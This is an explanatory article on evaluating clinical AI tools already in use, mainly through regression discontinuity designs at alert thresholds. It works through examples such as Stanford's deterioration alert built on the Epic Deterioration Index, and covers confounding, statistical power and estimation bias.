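# Quasi-experimental designs for evaluating clinical AI already in use

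## Clinical AI as an intervention, and what a fair comparison requires

Researchers use quasi-experimental designs to estimate the effect of an intervention that they did not assign at random. Economists and public health researchers have long used these designs to study laws, taxes and vaccination programmes. They matter for clinical AI because hospitals often introduce it across a whole ward or health system without a randomised trial, and only later ask whether it has helped patients.

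Clinical AI software varies widely. A deterioration alert combines vital signs and laboratory results to warn staff that a ward patient may soon need intensive care. A sepsis alert uses the same kinds of data to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Image-reading software marks suspicious areas on scans or live endoscopy video. Note-writing software drafts the record of a consultation, and some newer tools use large language models to comment on a clinician's diagnosis and treatment plan during the visit.

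### What a hospital switches on

A prediction model on its own produces a number. In a deterioration alert, that number is a risk score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a message appears on a screen or pager. A nurse may miss the message, or may see it and decide whether to call a doctor. The doctor may decide that the patient is fine, or may order antibiotics or a transfer, which is the only step that directly affects the patient.

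In *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare*, McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2023) call a clinical model and the arrangements for using it an "intervention ensemble", an idea they take from drug research. A drug can help, do nothing or kill, depending on the dose, the schedule and the patients who receive it. For a clinical model, the ensemble includes the use case, the way its output enters decisions, the conditions under which it works, the monitoring after launch and the staff. McCradden and colleagues cite fieldwork on Sepsis Watch, a sepsis warning tool whose efficacy depended heavily on nurses who pressed care teams to respond. A second hospital that installs the model without those nurses is therefore using a different intervention.

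An estimate of "the effect of the alert" therefore applies to a specific combination of model, display, threshold, staff training, and resulting actions. Changing the threshold changes the intervention, even if the model stays the same.

### Why accuracy does not settle whether patients do better

Developers usually report how well a model predicts, often using the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) argues that such measures have no connection with what happens once people act on the model's output. According to the paper, a useful tool must change decisions in ways that improve outcomes, and measuring that improvement is a problem of causal inference.

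Even an accurate score may not improve patients' outcomes. Staff may already know who is sick, they may have stopped reading the alerts, or no treatment may work better when given earlier. McCradden and colleagues note that in cancer screening, computer-aided detection reliably finds abnormalities, but many are benign, and finding them may lead only to anxiety and low-value tests. The REVEAL-HF trial randomised patients admitted with acute heart failure at four Yale-affiliated centres to test whether showing clinicians prognostic information would help, and found no effect on its outcomes. Its principal investigator, Tariq Ahmad, told The Hospitalist that the result cast doubt on the idea that accurate prognosis alone improves decisions, and conceded that many clinicians may have ignored the alert.

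A model can also be less accurate in clinical use than in development. Joshi and colleagues give the example of models that detect structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap and common test. The true diagnosis comes from an echocardiogram, so developers can check a model only on patients who had one, mostly people whose doctors already had a reason to order it. Suppose a model catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of people without the disease. If 20% of the checked patients have the disease, two in three flags are correct. If only 4% of everyone with an ECG has it, one in four flags from the same model is correct.

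Hospitals can discover this kind of problem by running a model in silent mode, on live data but without showing its output to clinicians. Joshi and colleagues describe a silent run of a model for obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, in infants. The model's performance had deteriorated because the new patients differed in age and in the mix of left and right kidneys, and the images came in another format. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, add that a silent period lets a hospital choose thresholds and test how the software fits into the workflow. A silent run cannot reveal an effect on patients, since nobody acts on the output, but it does leave a useful log of who would have triggered an alert.

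### Potential outcomes and the alerted patient

Whether a patient survives a hospital stay may depend on whether an AI alert is in use. The patient's outcome with the alert and outcome without it are called potential outcomes, and the alert's effect on that patient is the difference between them. A hospital only ever observes one of the two, so nobody can see this difference. A study can at best estimate the average difference over a group by using other people's outcomes in place of the missing ones, and the comparison is fair if those outcomes are good substitutes.

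Unalerted patients are a very poor comparison group for alerted patients. Suppose a ward admits 1,000 patients and the alert fires for the 100 with the highest risk scores. Without the alert, 30 of those 100 would die. With it, staff reach some of them sooner and 24 die. Of the other 900 patients, 18 die whether or not the ward uses the alert. The alert saves six lives, but an analyst comparing the two groups would find that 24% of alerted patients died against 2% of the rest, and might conclude that alerts multiply the risk of death by twelve.

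The gap of 22 percentage points has two components:

observed gap = effect on alerted patients + gap that would have existed anyway

(24 − 2) = (24 − 30) + (30 − 2)

22 = −6 + 28

The 28 points come from confounding, which occurs when the compared groups differ in something other than the tool that affects the outcome. Here the confounder is severity of illness, because the alert is designed to identify sicker patients. The usual remedy is to compare patients of equal severity, but on this ward every patient above the threshold triggered the alert and no patient below it did, so no alerted patient had the same score as an unalerted one. With other tools, clinicians decide when to use the software, and comparable patients do exist in both groups. Adjustment can then account only for recorded differences, and a nurse's unease about how a patient looks is often not recorded.

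Even a study free of confounding must specify its estimand, the exact effect it aims to measure. This means defining the patients, the intervention, the comparison and the outcome. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients admitted to a ward trigger an alert, and the alerts reduce deaths from 48 to 42 per 1,000 admissions, with all of the reduction among alerted patients. The benefit is 6 fewer deaths per 100 alerted patients, or 0.6 fewer per 100 admissions. Both figures are correct, but they belong to different estimands because they cover different patients. The comparison deserves more attention than it tends to get, because the ward may already have used an older scoring system before the new alert.

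### What randomisation secures

A randomised trial assigns patients, clinicians or sites to the tool or to a comparator by chance. On the invented ward, staff could toss a coin for each admission, showing the alert for heads and running it in silent mode for tails. On average, each group would contain 50 patients above the threshold, of whom 12 would die with the alert displayed and 15 without it. The analyst could use the silent log to identify the 50 patients whose alerts were hidden, then compare death rates of 24% and 30% to recover the true effect. The coin toss is unrelated to age, frailty or a nurse's unease, so any difference between the groups at the start is due to chance, whether or not anyone recorded it. Analysts can use statistical theory to estimate how large such differences are likely to be.

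Chance could easily explain the difference between 12 deaths and 15. A trial would need about 850 patients above the threshold in each arm to have an 80% probability of detecting a fall in mortality from 30% to 24% at the 5% significance level. On this ward, that would require roughly 17,000 admissions.

Randomisation determines which group patients start in, but they can change groups afterwards. At the University of Virginia, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and Clark randomised beds to test a display of patients' changing risk of deterioration, together with staff education. Outcomes did not improve. But clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, which removed those patients from the analysis, and sicker patients tended to move towards the displays. These moves reintroduced confounding, so the null result is weaker evidence than we would expect from a randomised trial.

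A clinician who has seen an AI tool's advice on one patient may treat the next one differently, a problem known as contamination. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a language-model tool inside the medical record at 16 clinics in Kenya. To limit contamination, the trial randomised 103 clinical officers, who are practitioners with a three-year diploma, rather than the 9,691 patients. Expert reviewers judged notes from the tool's users to be better, with 1.71 times the odds of an appropriate treatment plan. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the tool's arm and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which is compatible with a modest benefit or with none.

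The raw rates and the adjusted ratio lean in opposite directions because the trial randomised so few units. One clinic contributed 585 patients to the control arm and only 90 to the tool's arm. Contamination still occurred when a configuration error briefly gave some control clinicians access to the tool.

### Why trials are few, and what they have found

The plainest reason not to run a randomized trial is the cost of enrolling enough patients. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as death or hospital admission would have taken more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial. Some researchers also argue that trials are too slow for software that keeps changing. Clinicians who believe that an alert saves lives have an ethical objection to hiding it from half their patients. This objection assumes that the alert works, which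 is what the trial would test, but it may well carry weight in a hospital that has already paid for the tool and trained its staff.

The law often does not require clinical AI to be tested in a trial. The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported that a 2016 US law exempted many types of medical software from federal review, including tools that help doctors make decisions. Federal review does not always require a trial either. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) examined the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared or approved by December 2025 and could link 34 of the 1,357 to registered prospective trials. Three had evidence on outcomes such as mortality, morbidity or readmission. Lunde attributes the lack of evidence to financial incentives, the logistics of multi-centre trials and a regulatory route that lets makers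 rely on similarity to an earlier device.

*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) found 86 trials published between January 2018 and November 2023, of which 70 had a favourable primary result. These totals somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence. Fifty-four trials took place at a single centre, and 46 had a primary endpoint of diagnostic yield or performance, such as the number of polyps found. Thirty-seven were in gastroenterology, and four groups had run 24 of those. Han and colleagues also thought publication bias was likely. Their review excluded linear risk scores such as logistic regression, which some hospital alerts use.

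Newer reviews use different counting rules, so their totals do not form a trend. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, searched up to January 2026 and included 54 randomised trials, 40 of them positive. The 15 trials of predictive and decision-support tools, a category that includes deterioration alerts, gave mixed results that depended on how well the tool fitted the workflow. For generative AI, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, found 73 trials up to April 2026, with a median of 100 participants. Only 23% of the reports gave full details of the algorithm's version, so readers cannot be sure what the others tested. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) counted 4,609 clinical studies of language models up to September 2025. Of these, 1,048 used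 real patient data, including 19 prospective randomised trials.

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*, an April 2026 article in *Nature Medicine* by Anna Goldenberg of the University of Toronto and Jenna Wiens of the University of Michigan says there is little information on whether healthcare AI improves patient outcomes, because most research measures how algorithms perform on retrospective or tightly controlled data. Goldenberg and Wiens call for more randomised trials, as well as other prospective studies and monitoring after deployment.

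### Comparisons that a roll-out leaves behind

For a tool already in use, the alternative to a trial is a quasi-experiment, which estimates a causal effect from a comparison the investigators did not randomise. Some quasi-experiments are natural experiments, in which events or rules outside the study expose similar people to different care for reasons unrelated to their outcomes. Such events can come from a hospital's software schedule, and such rules from an alert's settings.

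When an alert has a fixed threshold, a regression discontinuity design can compare patients just above it with those just below, whose scores are almost identical. Researchers can also compare patients who came before the tool was introduced with those who came after, although the season, staffing and mix of illnesses may have changed as well. Large health systems often introduce a tool at one hospital after another, and the hospitals still waiting give some idea of what would have happened in the same months without it. Once the tool is available everywhere, some clinicians use it for nearly every patient and others hardly at all, so similar patients can receive different care depending on who is on duty. Comparing their outcomes is less informative if the clinicians who use the tool often differ from their colleagues in other ways that affect patients.

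## How a regression discontinuity design works at an alert threshold

A regression discontinuity design estimates the effect of an intervention by comparing people just above a threshold with people just below it. In *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2019) credit the idea to Thistlethwaite and Campbell, who published it in 1960 in a study of merit awards for students. Medical researchers have been slow to adopt the design, even though doctors use thresholds for blood pressure, cholesterol and many other measurements.

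Suppose a deterioration alert uses a risk score from 0 to 100 and fires for patients who score 60 or more. The score is the running variable, the continuous quantity that a rule compares with the threshold.

A patient who scores 60.1 is about as ill as one who scores 59.9, but with an alert threshold of 60, only the first triggers the alert. If outcomes are clearly better just above 60 than just below it, the alert is the most likely reason. Odeh-Couvertier and Zayas-Cabán (2025) note in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* that existing versions of the design assume a fixed model and threshold.

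### Why a jump at the threshold measures an effect

Let X be a patient's risk score, c the threshold and Y the outcome, and write the potential outcomes as Y(1) with the alert and Y(0) without it. The estimand is the average effect among patients whose score is exactly c:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = c]

Here E[ … | X = c] means the average over patients with that score.

Above the threshold every patient triggers the alert, so the average outcome that the hospital observes at any score is the average of Y(1). Below the threshold it observes the average of Y(0). Now assume that both averages are continuous at c, which means that neither changes abruptly there. As the score x comes down towards c, the observed average approaches the average of Y(1) at c. As x rises towards c from below, the observed average approaches the average of Y(0) at c. The difference between the two limits is therefore the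 estimand:

lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = c]

Hahn, Todd and van der Klaauw formalised this argument in 2001. The risk of death can rise steeply with the score, as long as it would not jump at 60 without the alert. The argument also covers unrecorded confounders, such as a nurse's unease about a patient, if they also change gradually with the score. This continuity assumption fails if something else that affects outcomes changes at the same threshold. For example, if the hospital also moves patients who score 60 to monitored beds, outcomes would jump there even without the alert, and an analyst could mistake the effect of the beds for that of the alert.

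Some researchers justify the design another way, by regarding patients near the threshold as if they had been randomised. Calonico, Jawadekar and colleagues (2024), in *Regression discontinuity design studies*, give the example of two people with systolic blood pressures of 139 and 141 mm Hg, on either side of a treatment threshold of 140. Very small fluctuations in the readings would have changed their treatment recommendations. In *Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology*, Oldenburg, Moscoe and Bärnighausen (2016) show that a randomised trial is a special case of the design. Suppose researchers give each patient a random number between 0 and 10 and treat those who draw 5 or more. The number is unrelated to health, so patients who draw 1 make as good a comparison group as those who draw 4.9.

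Developers build a risk score to predict the outcome, so it is not like a random number. Suppose the death rate rises by one percentage point for each point on the score, and an analyst treats all patients scoring between 55 and 65 as randomised. If scores are spread evenly over that range, patients above the threshold score 5 points higher on average than those below. Their death rate would be 5 percentage points higher even if the alert did nothing. A continuity-based analysis allows for this slope, so it is usually the safer choice for a deterioration alert.

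The continuity and local randomisation approaches can give similar estimates. O'Keeffe and Petersen (2025), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs in Epidemiology*, applied both to simulated data on 2,000 men, modelled on British primary care records. Guidelines recommended statins for men whose predicted ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease was at least 10%. The continuity analysis estimated that statins lowered LDL cholesterol by 1.11 mmol/L (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 1.89), and the local randomisation analysis estimated a reduction of 1.08 mmol/L (0.93 to 1.23). The local randomisation interval is much narrower partly because that analysis used a wider range of risk scores and partly because it made a stronger assumption.

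### Fitting a line on each side

Few patients score exactly 60, so analysts estimate the two limits from patients nearby. The standard method, local linear regression, has four steps:

1. Choose a bandwidth h and keep the patients whose scores lie between c − h and c + h.
2. Give more weight to patients closer to the threshold.
3. Fit one straight line to the outcomes of patients above the threshold and another to those of patients below it.
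4. Subtract the height of the lower group's line at c from the height of the upper group's line at c.

The function that sets the weights, called a kernel, is usually triangular, with weight 1 − |X − c|/h. At a bandwidth of 10, a patient who scores 61 has a weight of 0.9 and one who scores 69 has a weight of 0.1. Cattaneo and colleagues report that the choice of kernel typically makes little difference. They prefer straight lines to complex curves, which tend to be unreliable at the edge of the data, where the estimate has to be accurate.

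The bandwidth matters more. Over a wide range of scores, the relationship between score and outcome probably curves, so a straight line will miss its true height at the threshold. This error is bias. A narrower bandwidth reduces the bias but leaves fewer patients, which increases the variance, the amount by which the estimate would differ from sample to sample. Standard software chooses the bandwidth that minimises the expected squared error, which for straight lines is approximately

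h⁴B² + V/(nh)

where n is the number of patients, B depends on how sharply the true relationship curves, and V depends on how much outcomes vary and how many patients score near the threshold. Doubling the bandwidth multiplies the squared bias by 16 and halves the variance. The best bandwidth shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as many patients. An automatic choice also prevents analysts from trying one bandwidth after another until they like the result.

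Some bias remains even at the best bandwidth, and confidence intervals should allow for it. Cattaneo and colleagues illustrate this with Turkish municipal elections, in which the running variable is an Islamic party's margin of victory. They estimate that electing an Islamic mayor raised the proportion of young women who completed high school by 3.0 percentage points. The ordinary 95% confidence interval (0.2 to 5.8) excludes zero, but the bias-corrected interval (−0.3 to 6.3) includes it.

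Many clinical scores take only a limited set of values, a complication that Cattaneo, Keele and Titiunik (2023) discuss in *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications*. If an early warning score goes straight from 6 to 7, no patient scores just below 7, so the analyst has to extrapolate across the gap. Machine-learning models usually produce finer scores, but these help only if the hospital stores them without rounding.

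### When staff do not follow the alert

In a sharp design, everyone above the threshold receives the intervention and nobody below it does, while in a fuzzy design, crossing the threshold only changes the probability of receiving it. The same alert gives a sharp design if the analyst counts the alert itself as the intervention, and a fuzzy one if the intervention is an urgent bedside review, because staff ignore some alerts and review some patients who never triggered one.

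Suppose the proportion of patients who receive an urgent review jumps from 5% to 80% at the threshold, while the proportion who deteriorate seriously falls by 10 percentage points, from 40% to 30%. The 10 points are the effect of triggering the alert, whatever staff then do. This corresponds to the intention-to-treat effect in a trial, which compares patients by the group that chance assigned them to. To find the effect of the review, the analyst divides patients near the threshold by how they would be treated on each side of it:

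| Type of patient | Share | Review without alert | Review with alert | Contribution to the 10-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 5% | Yes | Yes | None |
| Compliers | 75% | No | Yes | 0.75 × effect of review |
| Never-takers | 20% | No | No | None |

Only the compliers' care changes at the threshold, so the whole fall must come from them. The effect of a review among compliers is therefore 10/0.75, or a fall of 13.3 points. In general:

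effect among compliers = jump in average outcome ÷ jump in probability of receiving the intervention

Both jumps are differences between limits from above and below, as in the sharp design.

Besides continuity, this ratio requires that crossing the threshold affect the outcome only through the review, which is doubtful for many alerts. A nurse who sees an alert may check the patient more often without calling anyone. If that extra attention accounts for 1 of the 10 points, the reviews account for 9, and their true effect among compliers is 12 points. O'Keeffe and Petersen note that no test can verify this assumption, so researchers have to justify it using what they know about the ward.

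The table also leaves out defiers, patients who would receive a review without the alert but not with it. A ward might have some if the study counts only doctors' reviews, and doctors visit patients who worry them but leave alerted patients to a team of nurses. Any defiers' contribution would offset that of the compliers, so the ratio would no longer give the compliers' average effect.

Finally, receipt of the intervention must jump clearly at the threshold. If the jump is small, the ratio becomes very imprecise. The ratio also combines two uncertain estimates, which complicates the calculation of its variance, as O'Keeffe and Baio (2016) explain in *Approaches to the Estimation of the Local Average Treatment Effect*.

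*Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2026) describes a study by Goulden and colleagues of 156,028 emergency patients who had a D-dimer test, a blood test that helps doctors decide whether to scan for a clot in the lungs. The scan uses a contrast dye that doctors feared might damage the kidneys. Crossing the D-dimer threshold changed a standard measure of kidney function by −0.1 units (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 1.1). Among patients who had the scan because of the threshold, the estimated effect was −0.4 units (−4.9 to 4.0). The second estimate is less precise, with an interval nearly four times as wide, which suggests that crossing the threshold led to a scan for only about one patient in four.

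For a hospital deciding whether to keep an alert, the effect of crossing the threshold is often more useful than the effect among compliers, because it accounts for the alerts that staff ignore. Estimating it also does not require a record of who received a review.

### Checking the assumptions

Because one potential outcome is always missing, no check can prove continuity. Analysts can only look for signs that it fails.

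One sign of manipulation is bunching of scores on one side of the threshold. A nurse who expects a needless alert might repeat a blood pressure reading until the score drops below 60. If this happens often, too many patients will score just under the threshold and too few just over it. In 2008, McCrary proposed a test for such a jump in the number of patients at the threshold. The test can miss a real jump in a small sample, and it will miss manipulation that moves equal numbers of patients up and down. It also does not show who moved the scores or why.

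The analyst also has to choose one score per patient, because the software recalculates the score many times during a stay. An evaluation of a deterioration alert at Stanford used the highest score, which shows whether the patient ever triggered an alert. But an alert can change the scores that follow. For example, a patient might trigger the alert with a first score of 60 and have reached 75 without treatment. If treatment brings the second score down to 55, the highest score remains 60 and the patient appears to be a borderline case. A similar patient who starts at 59 triggers no alert at first, goes on to 75, and does not appear near the threshold. The group just above the threshold is therefore sicker than the group just below, which makes the alert look less effective than it is.

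*Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) shows how large this bias can be, with an example in which a true fall in risk of 4 percentage points appears as a rise of 1 point. In that example, alerts lower some patients' later scores and raise others', and the two effects cancel out, leaving the distribution of highest scores exactly smooth. McCrary's test would therefore miss the bias. Scores might rise after an alert if closer monitoring records worse vital signs, but the paper does not show that this cancellation happens in any hospital. If alerts can move scores in only one direction, an exactly smooth distribution rules out this bias.

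The remedy is to use a score that no alert can have affected, such as the first score of the stay. Some patients who start below the threshold will trigger an alert later, so the design becomes fuzzy. In Hait's simulations, this approach gave an average estimate of −3.9 points, close to the true effect of −4. The approach assumes that early and late alerts have the same effect.

Analysts can also check whether patients on either side of the threshold are similar by repeating the analysis with age, diagnosis or an earlier laboratory result as the outcome. None of these should jump at the threshold, because they predate the alert. A jump suggests that the groups are not comparable. In the D-dimer study, patients above the threshold were about ten years older on average than those below it, but the gap was much smaller near the threshold. Even without a jump, the groups may still differ in unrecorded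 characteristics, and this check cannot detect a second intervention at the same threshold, such as the monitored beds.

Placebo thresholds are scores at which nothing changes, such as 50 or 70 when the real threshold is 60. The analyst looks for a jump in outcomes there, using only patients on one side of the real threshold so they all have the same alert status. A jump at 50 may mean that outcomes are naturally uneven or that the straight lines fit badly, which casts doubt on a similar jump at 60. But Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik caution that smooth outcomes elsewhere are neither necessary nor sufficient for continuity at the real threshold.

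Hospitals that first ran the model in silent mode can run a more direct placebo test. Nobody saw the alerts then, so outcomes should not jump at a score of 60. A jump would point to another cause, such as an older rule that already changed patients' care at about the same score. The test cannot detect problems that begin when the alerts go live, such as staff nudging scores they can now see, alerts altering later scores, or a bed policy that starts on the same day.

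Repeating the analysis at other bandwidths shows whether the result depends on the bandwidth chosen. This is useful only close to the best bandwidth, because much wider ones add bias and much narrower ones add noise. Analysts may also leave out the patients closest to the threshold, whose scores staff could most easily push across it. But some errors persist at every bandwidth. In a simulation of an alert with no effect, Hait found that using the highest score produced a false effect of about 5 percentage points. Halving the bandwidth left the average error unchanged. It reduced the share of statistically significant results from 31% to 18%, but only because the estimates were less precise.

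### Whose effect the design measures

Even a flawless analysis gives only a local effect, the average among patients at the threshold. For a deterioration alert, these are the patients with the lowest scores among those who trigger it. On the invented ward, the alert saved six of the 100 patients who triggered it. If all six had scores far above the threshold, a regression discontinuity design would find no effect on mortality. If instead borderline patients benefited and the sickest were too ill to be helped, the design would find a larger effect than the average among all patients who triggered the alert.

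The local effect is useful to a hospital considering a small change to its threshold. *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education Evaluations* (2008), a report from the US Institute of Education Sciences, makes this point about programmes that might expand to people just beyond the current threshold. A hospital that wants to know whether the alert is worth having at all needs the average effect over everyone who triggers it. To estimate that average from this design, analysts must assume something about the effect at other scores, for example that it is the same at all of them.

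### How many patients it takes

IES estimates that a regression discontinuity design typically needs three to four times as large a sample as a randomised design to achieve the same precision. The extra patients are necessary because the running variable and the intervention are strongly correlated. If r is that correlation and a straight line describes how the outcome changes with the score, the sample must grow by a factor of

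1/(1 − r²)

In a trial, r is zero on average and the factor is 1. With the threshold in the middle of a bell-shaped distribution of scores, r is about 0.80 and the factor is 2.75. If the scores are evenly spread instead, r is about 0.87 and the factor is 4.

Alerts usually fire for a minority of patients. When 10% of a bell-shaped distribution lies above the threshold, IES gives a factor of only 1.52 relative to a trial that gives 10% of its patients the intervention. That trial is itself inefficient, and relative to a trial with two equal groups, the factor is about 4.2.

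These figures probably understate the sample size needed, because they assume that one straight line fits patients at every score. Local regression discards everyone outside the bandwidth. Mathematica's *Statistical Power for Regression Discontinuity Designs in Education* used data from four education studies and found that the design needed 9 to 17 times as many students or schools as a randomised trial, mainly because of bandwidth selection.

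The trial on the invented ward needed about 1,700 patients above the threshold, or 17,000 admissions. Scores are spread fairly evenly within a narrow bandwidth, so a regression discontinuity design needs about four times as many patients as the trial. That is some 6,800 patients near the threshold, assuming the same death rates there, or 136,000 admissions if one in 20 falls within the bandwidth. Detecting an effect of the same size among compliers takes 1.8 times as many patients as that if crossing the threshold changes care for 75% of patients, and 16 times as many if it changes care for 25%.

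A large health system may already have that many admissions, but a single hospital would need years to accumulate them. Researchers in other fields have often published with too little data. *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design* (2021) examined 64 analyses in political science and found that only 22% had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, conventionally considered small. An alert study with similarly low power could easily find no significant effect even if the alert worked.

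## Discontinuity studies of tools in use

Stanford Hospital in California switched on a deterioration alert in 2021, and researchers there used its threshold to estimate the alert's effect. They had fewer than 1,000 patients near the threshold, while the invented ward would need about 6,800. Hundreds of hospitals use the same risk score, so the result matters beyond Stanford.

### The Stanford deterioration alert

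The alert relies on the Epic Deterioration Index, which Epic Systems supplies with its hospital record system. The index combines 31 clinical measures into a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. It predicts whether a patient will die in hospital, move to intensive care, suffer a cardiopulmonary arrest or need a rapid response team, the staff who respond urgently when a ward patient deteriorates. Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, class the index as machine learning, although it uses ordinal logistic regression, a long-established statistical method.

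Stanford tested the index on 6,232 of its own patients and chose a threshold of 65. At that threshold, about one alert in five preceded an escalation of care, and the alerts caught about one escalation in five. When a patient's score reached 65, the software sent the nurse and the doctor an alert with instructions to hold a huddle, a short meeting with a checklist of possible causes. They had to consider preventive measures but did not have to take any.

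The alert went live in one general medical unit in January 2021, in a second in May and in two more in October. By November 2022 these units had admitted 9,938 patients while the alert was running, and 963 of them had a peak score within 7 points of the threshold. The main outcome was any escalation of care, meaning a rapid-response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiopulmonary arrest.

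| Outcome | Bandwidth | Change at the threshold, percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Any escalation, bandwidth set by hand | 7.00 | −10.4 (−20.1 to −0.8) |
| Any escalation, automatic bandwidth | 6.09 | −11.9 (−22.3 to −1.5) |
| Any escalation, curved lines | 10.22 | −14.3 (−26.0 to −2.6) |
| Transfer to intensive care | 6.04 | −7.5 (−16.7 to 1.6) |
| Rapid-response call or arrest | 8.24 | −4.1 (−11.3 to 3.1) |
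| Any escalation or death | 8.17 | −7.0 (−16.6 to 2.6) |
| Death in hospital | 9.72 | −0.4 (−6.4 to 5.6) |
| Placebo test: any escalation, alert silent | 10.9 | +2.7 (−3.7 to 9.1) |

A fall of 10.4 points would be a very large benefit from a message and a meeting. The estimate's margin of error is nearly 10 points, so a much smaller estimate could not have been statistically significant. If the alert really prevented 5 escalations per 100 borderline patients, a study this imprecise would reach significance about one time in six, and any significant estimate would be about double the true effect or more. The estimate for deaths is close to zero, but its interval runs from about six fewer to six more deaths per 100 patients, so the alert's effect on mortality remains unknown.

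The software had chosen a bandwidth of 6.09 points. Gallo and colleagues thought that an outlying data point just below the threshold had distorted that choice, so they set the bandwidth to 7 themselves. This made the estimate slightly smaller, so the change is less suspect than a manual choice would normally be. The results at other bandwidths are a more serious concern. Every estimate from 1 to 15 points favoured the alert, but above 9 points the confidence intervals included zero. Wider bandwidths include more patients, so we would expect a real effect of 10 points to remain distinguishable from zero unless straight lines fit badly over the wider range. The analysis with curved lines found a large fall at a bandwidth of 10.22, which is some evidence of a bad fit. All the intervals are symmetrical around their estimates, as ordinary ones are, so they probably do not account for the bias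 that remains even at the best bandwidth.

The placebo test used patients whose scores the software had calculated silently, either before the launch or in units without the alert. The result makes it unlikely that escalations already fell sharply at 65 for some other reason. But the test used a bandwidth of 10.9 points, and at that width the straight-line estimate for the live alert was not significant either. In other checks, age, other illnesses and the timing of the highest score did not jump at the threshold.

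### When the alert can change the score

A patient who stays for four days has almost 400 scores. Gallo and colleagues used each patient's highest score up to the moment of any escalation or death, and acknowledged that an alert could change that score. They gave three reasons for not considering this a serious problem. Patients near the threshold had little or no delay between first reaching 65 and reaching their highest score. Scores did not bunch at the threshold. If the alert did lower patients' highest scores, they expected this to hide a real benefit rather than create a false one.

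The short delay between a patient's first score above the threshold and their highest score is weak evidence. When an alert leads to treatment that lowers a patient's later scores, the first score above the threshold is also the highest, so the delay is zero.

Hait provides some support for the third reason, but cites the Stanford study only as motivation and does not reanalyse its data. If an alert raises later scores, its estimated benefit can be too large, but the formula in Hait's simple two-score model puts the excess below one percentage point.

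The analysis excluded scores recorded after an escalation. Hait's model leaves out this complication, which could matter more at Stanford. Suppose 100 patients would have a highest score of 66, and 40 of them would go to intensive care at that point. With the alert running, the huddle leads staff to wait in 15 of those cases. Those 15 patients get worse, reach 75 and then go to intensive care. Of the 85 patients whose highest score is still 66, 25 have an escalation. The analyst sees the escalation rate at that score fall from 40% to 29%, although the alert has only delayed escalations.

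Such delays would also reduce the number of patients just above the threshold by 15%. McCrary's test for a jump in patient numbers could easily miss this drop, because the study had only about 70 patients for each point on the score. The published checks do not rule out delays as an explanation for the Stanford result, though none of this shows that delays do explain it. Hait also notes that a later exchange of letters between Goulden and the Stanford team covered the bandwidth and the timing of the highest score.

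Using the first score of the stay instead of the highest would have required many more admissions, because only about 8% of the Stanford patients ever reached 65 and probably far fewer arrived with a score close to it. Gallo and colleagues say they chose the highest score because it was feasible.

### What an escalation means

The main outcome includes rapid-response calls, so it can improve even if patients do not. If the huddle has already brought a doctor to the bedside, the nurse may no longer need to call the team. The separate estimates suggest that this is not the whole explanation, because transfers to intensive care appeared to fall by more than calls and arrests did, but neither fall was statistically significant.

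Transfers can also fall for reasons other than better health. A huddle might prompt staff to discuss a dying patient's wishes and agree that intensive care would not help. If that happened often, more patients would die without an escalation, and adding deaths to the outcome would shrink the apparent benefit. The estimate does shrink, from 10.4 points to 7.0, but the two analyses used different bandwidths and both are imprecise. Patients receiving only comfort care were not eligible for the alert, but Gallo and colleagues could not identify them and expected their inclusion to make the effect look smaller.

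A later evaluation of the same index had an outcome that is easier to interpret. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, sent alerts directly to rapid response teams. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals and appeared in *NEJM AI*. High risk meant a score above 60 (Pennic, 2026, *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*). After the launch, deaths among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Rapid-response calls rose from 25.3% of stays to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. Stanford's main outcome would have counted the extra calls as failures, even though the New Jersey alert was meant to prompt them.

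The New Jersey researchers compared patients before and after the launch, so other changes in the same period may have contributed to the fall in deaths. The odds of death fell by 24% based on the raw percentages, but by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk, so patients after the launch were probably somewhat less ill. The researchers credit staff training and greater awareness as well as the alerts. A discontinuity analysis around the alert threshold would be a useful check, because training and awareness should affect patients on both sides of the threshold.

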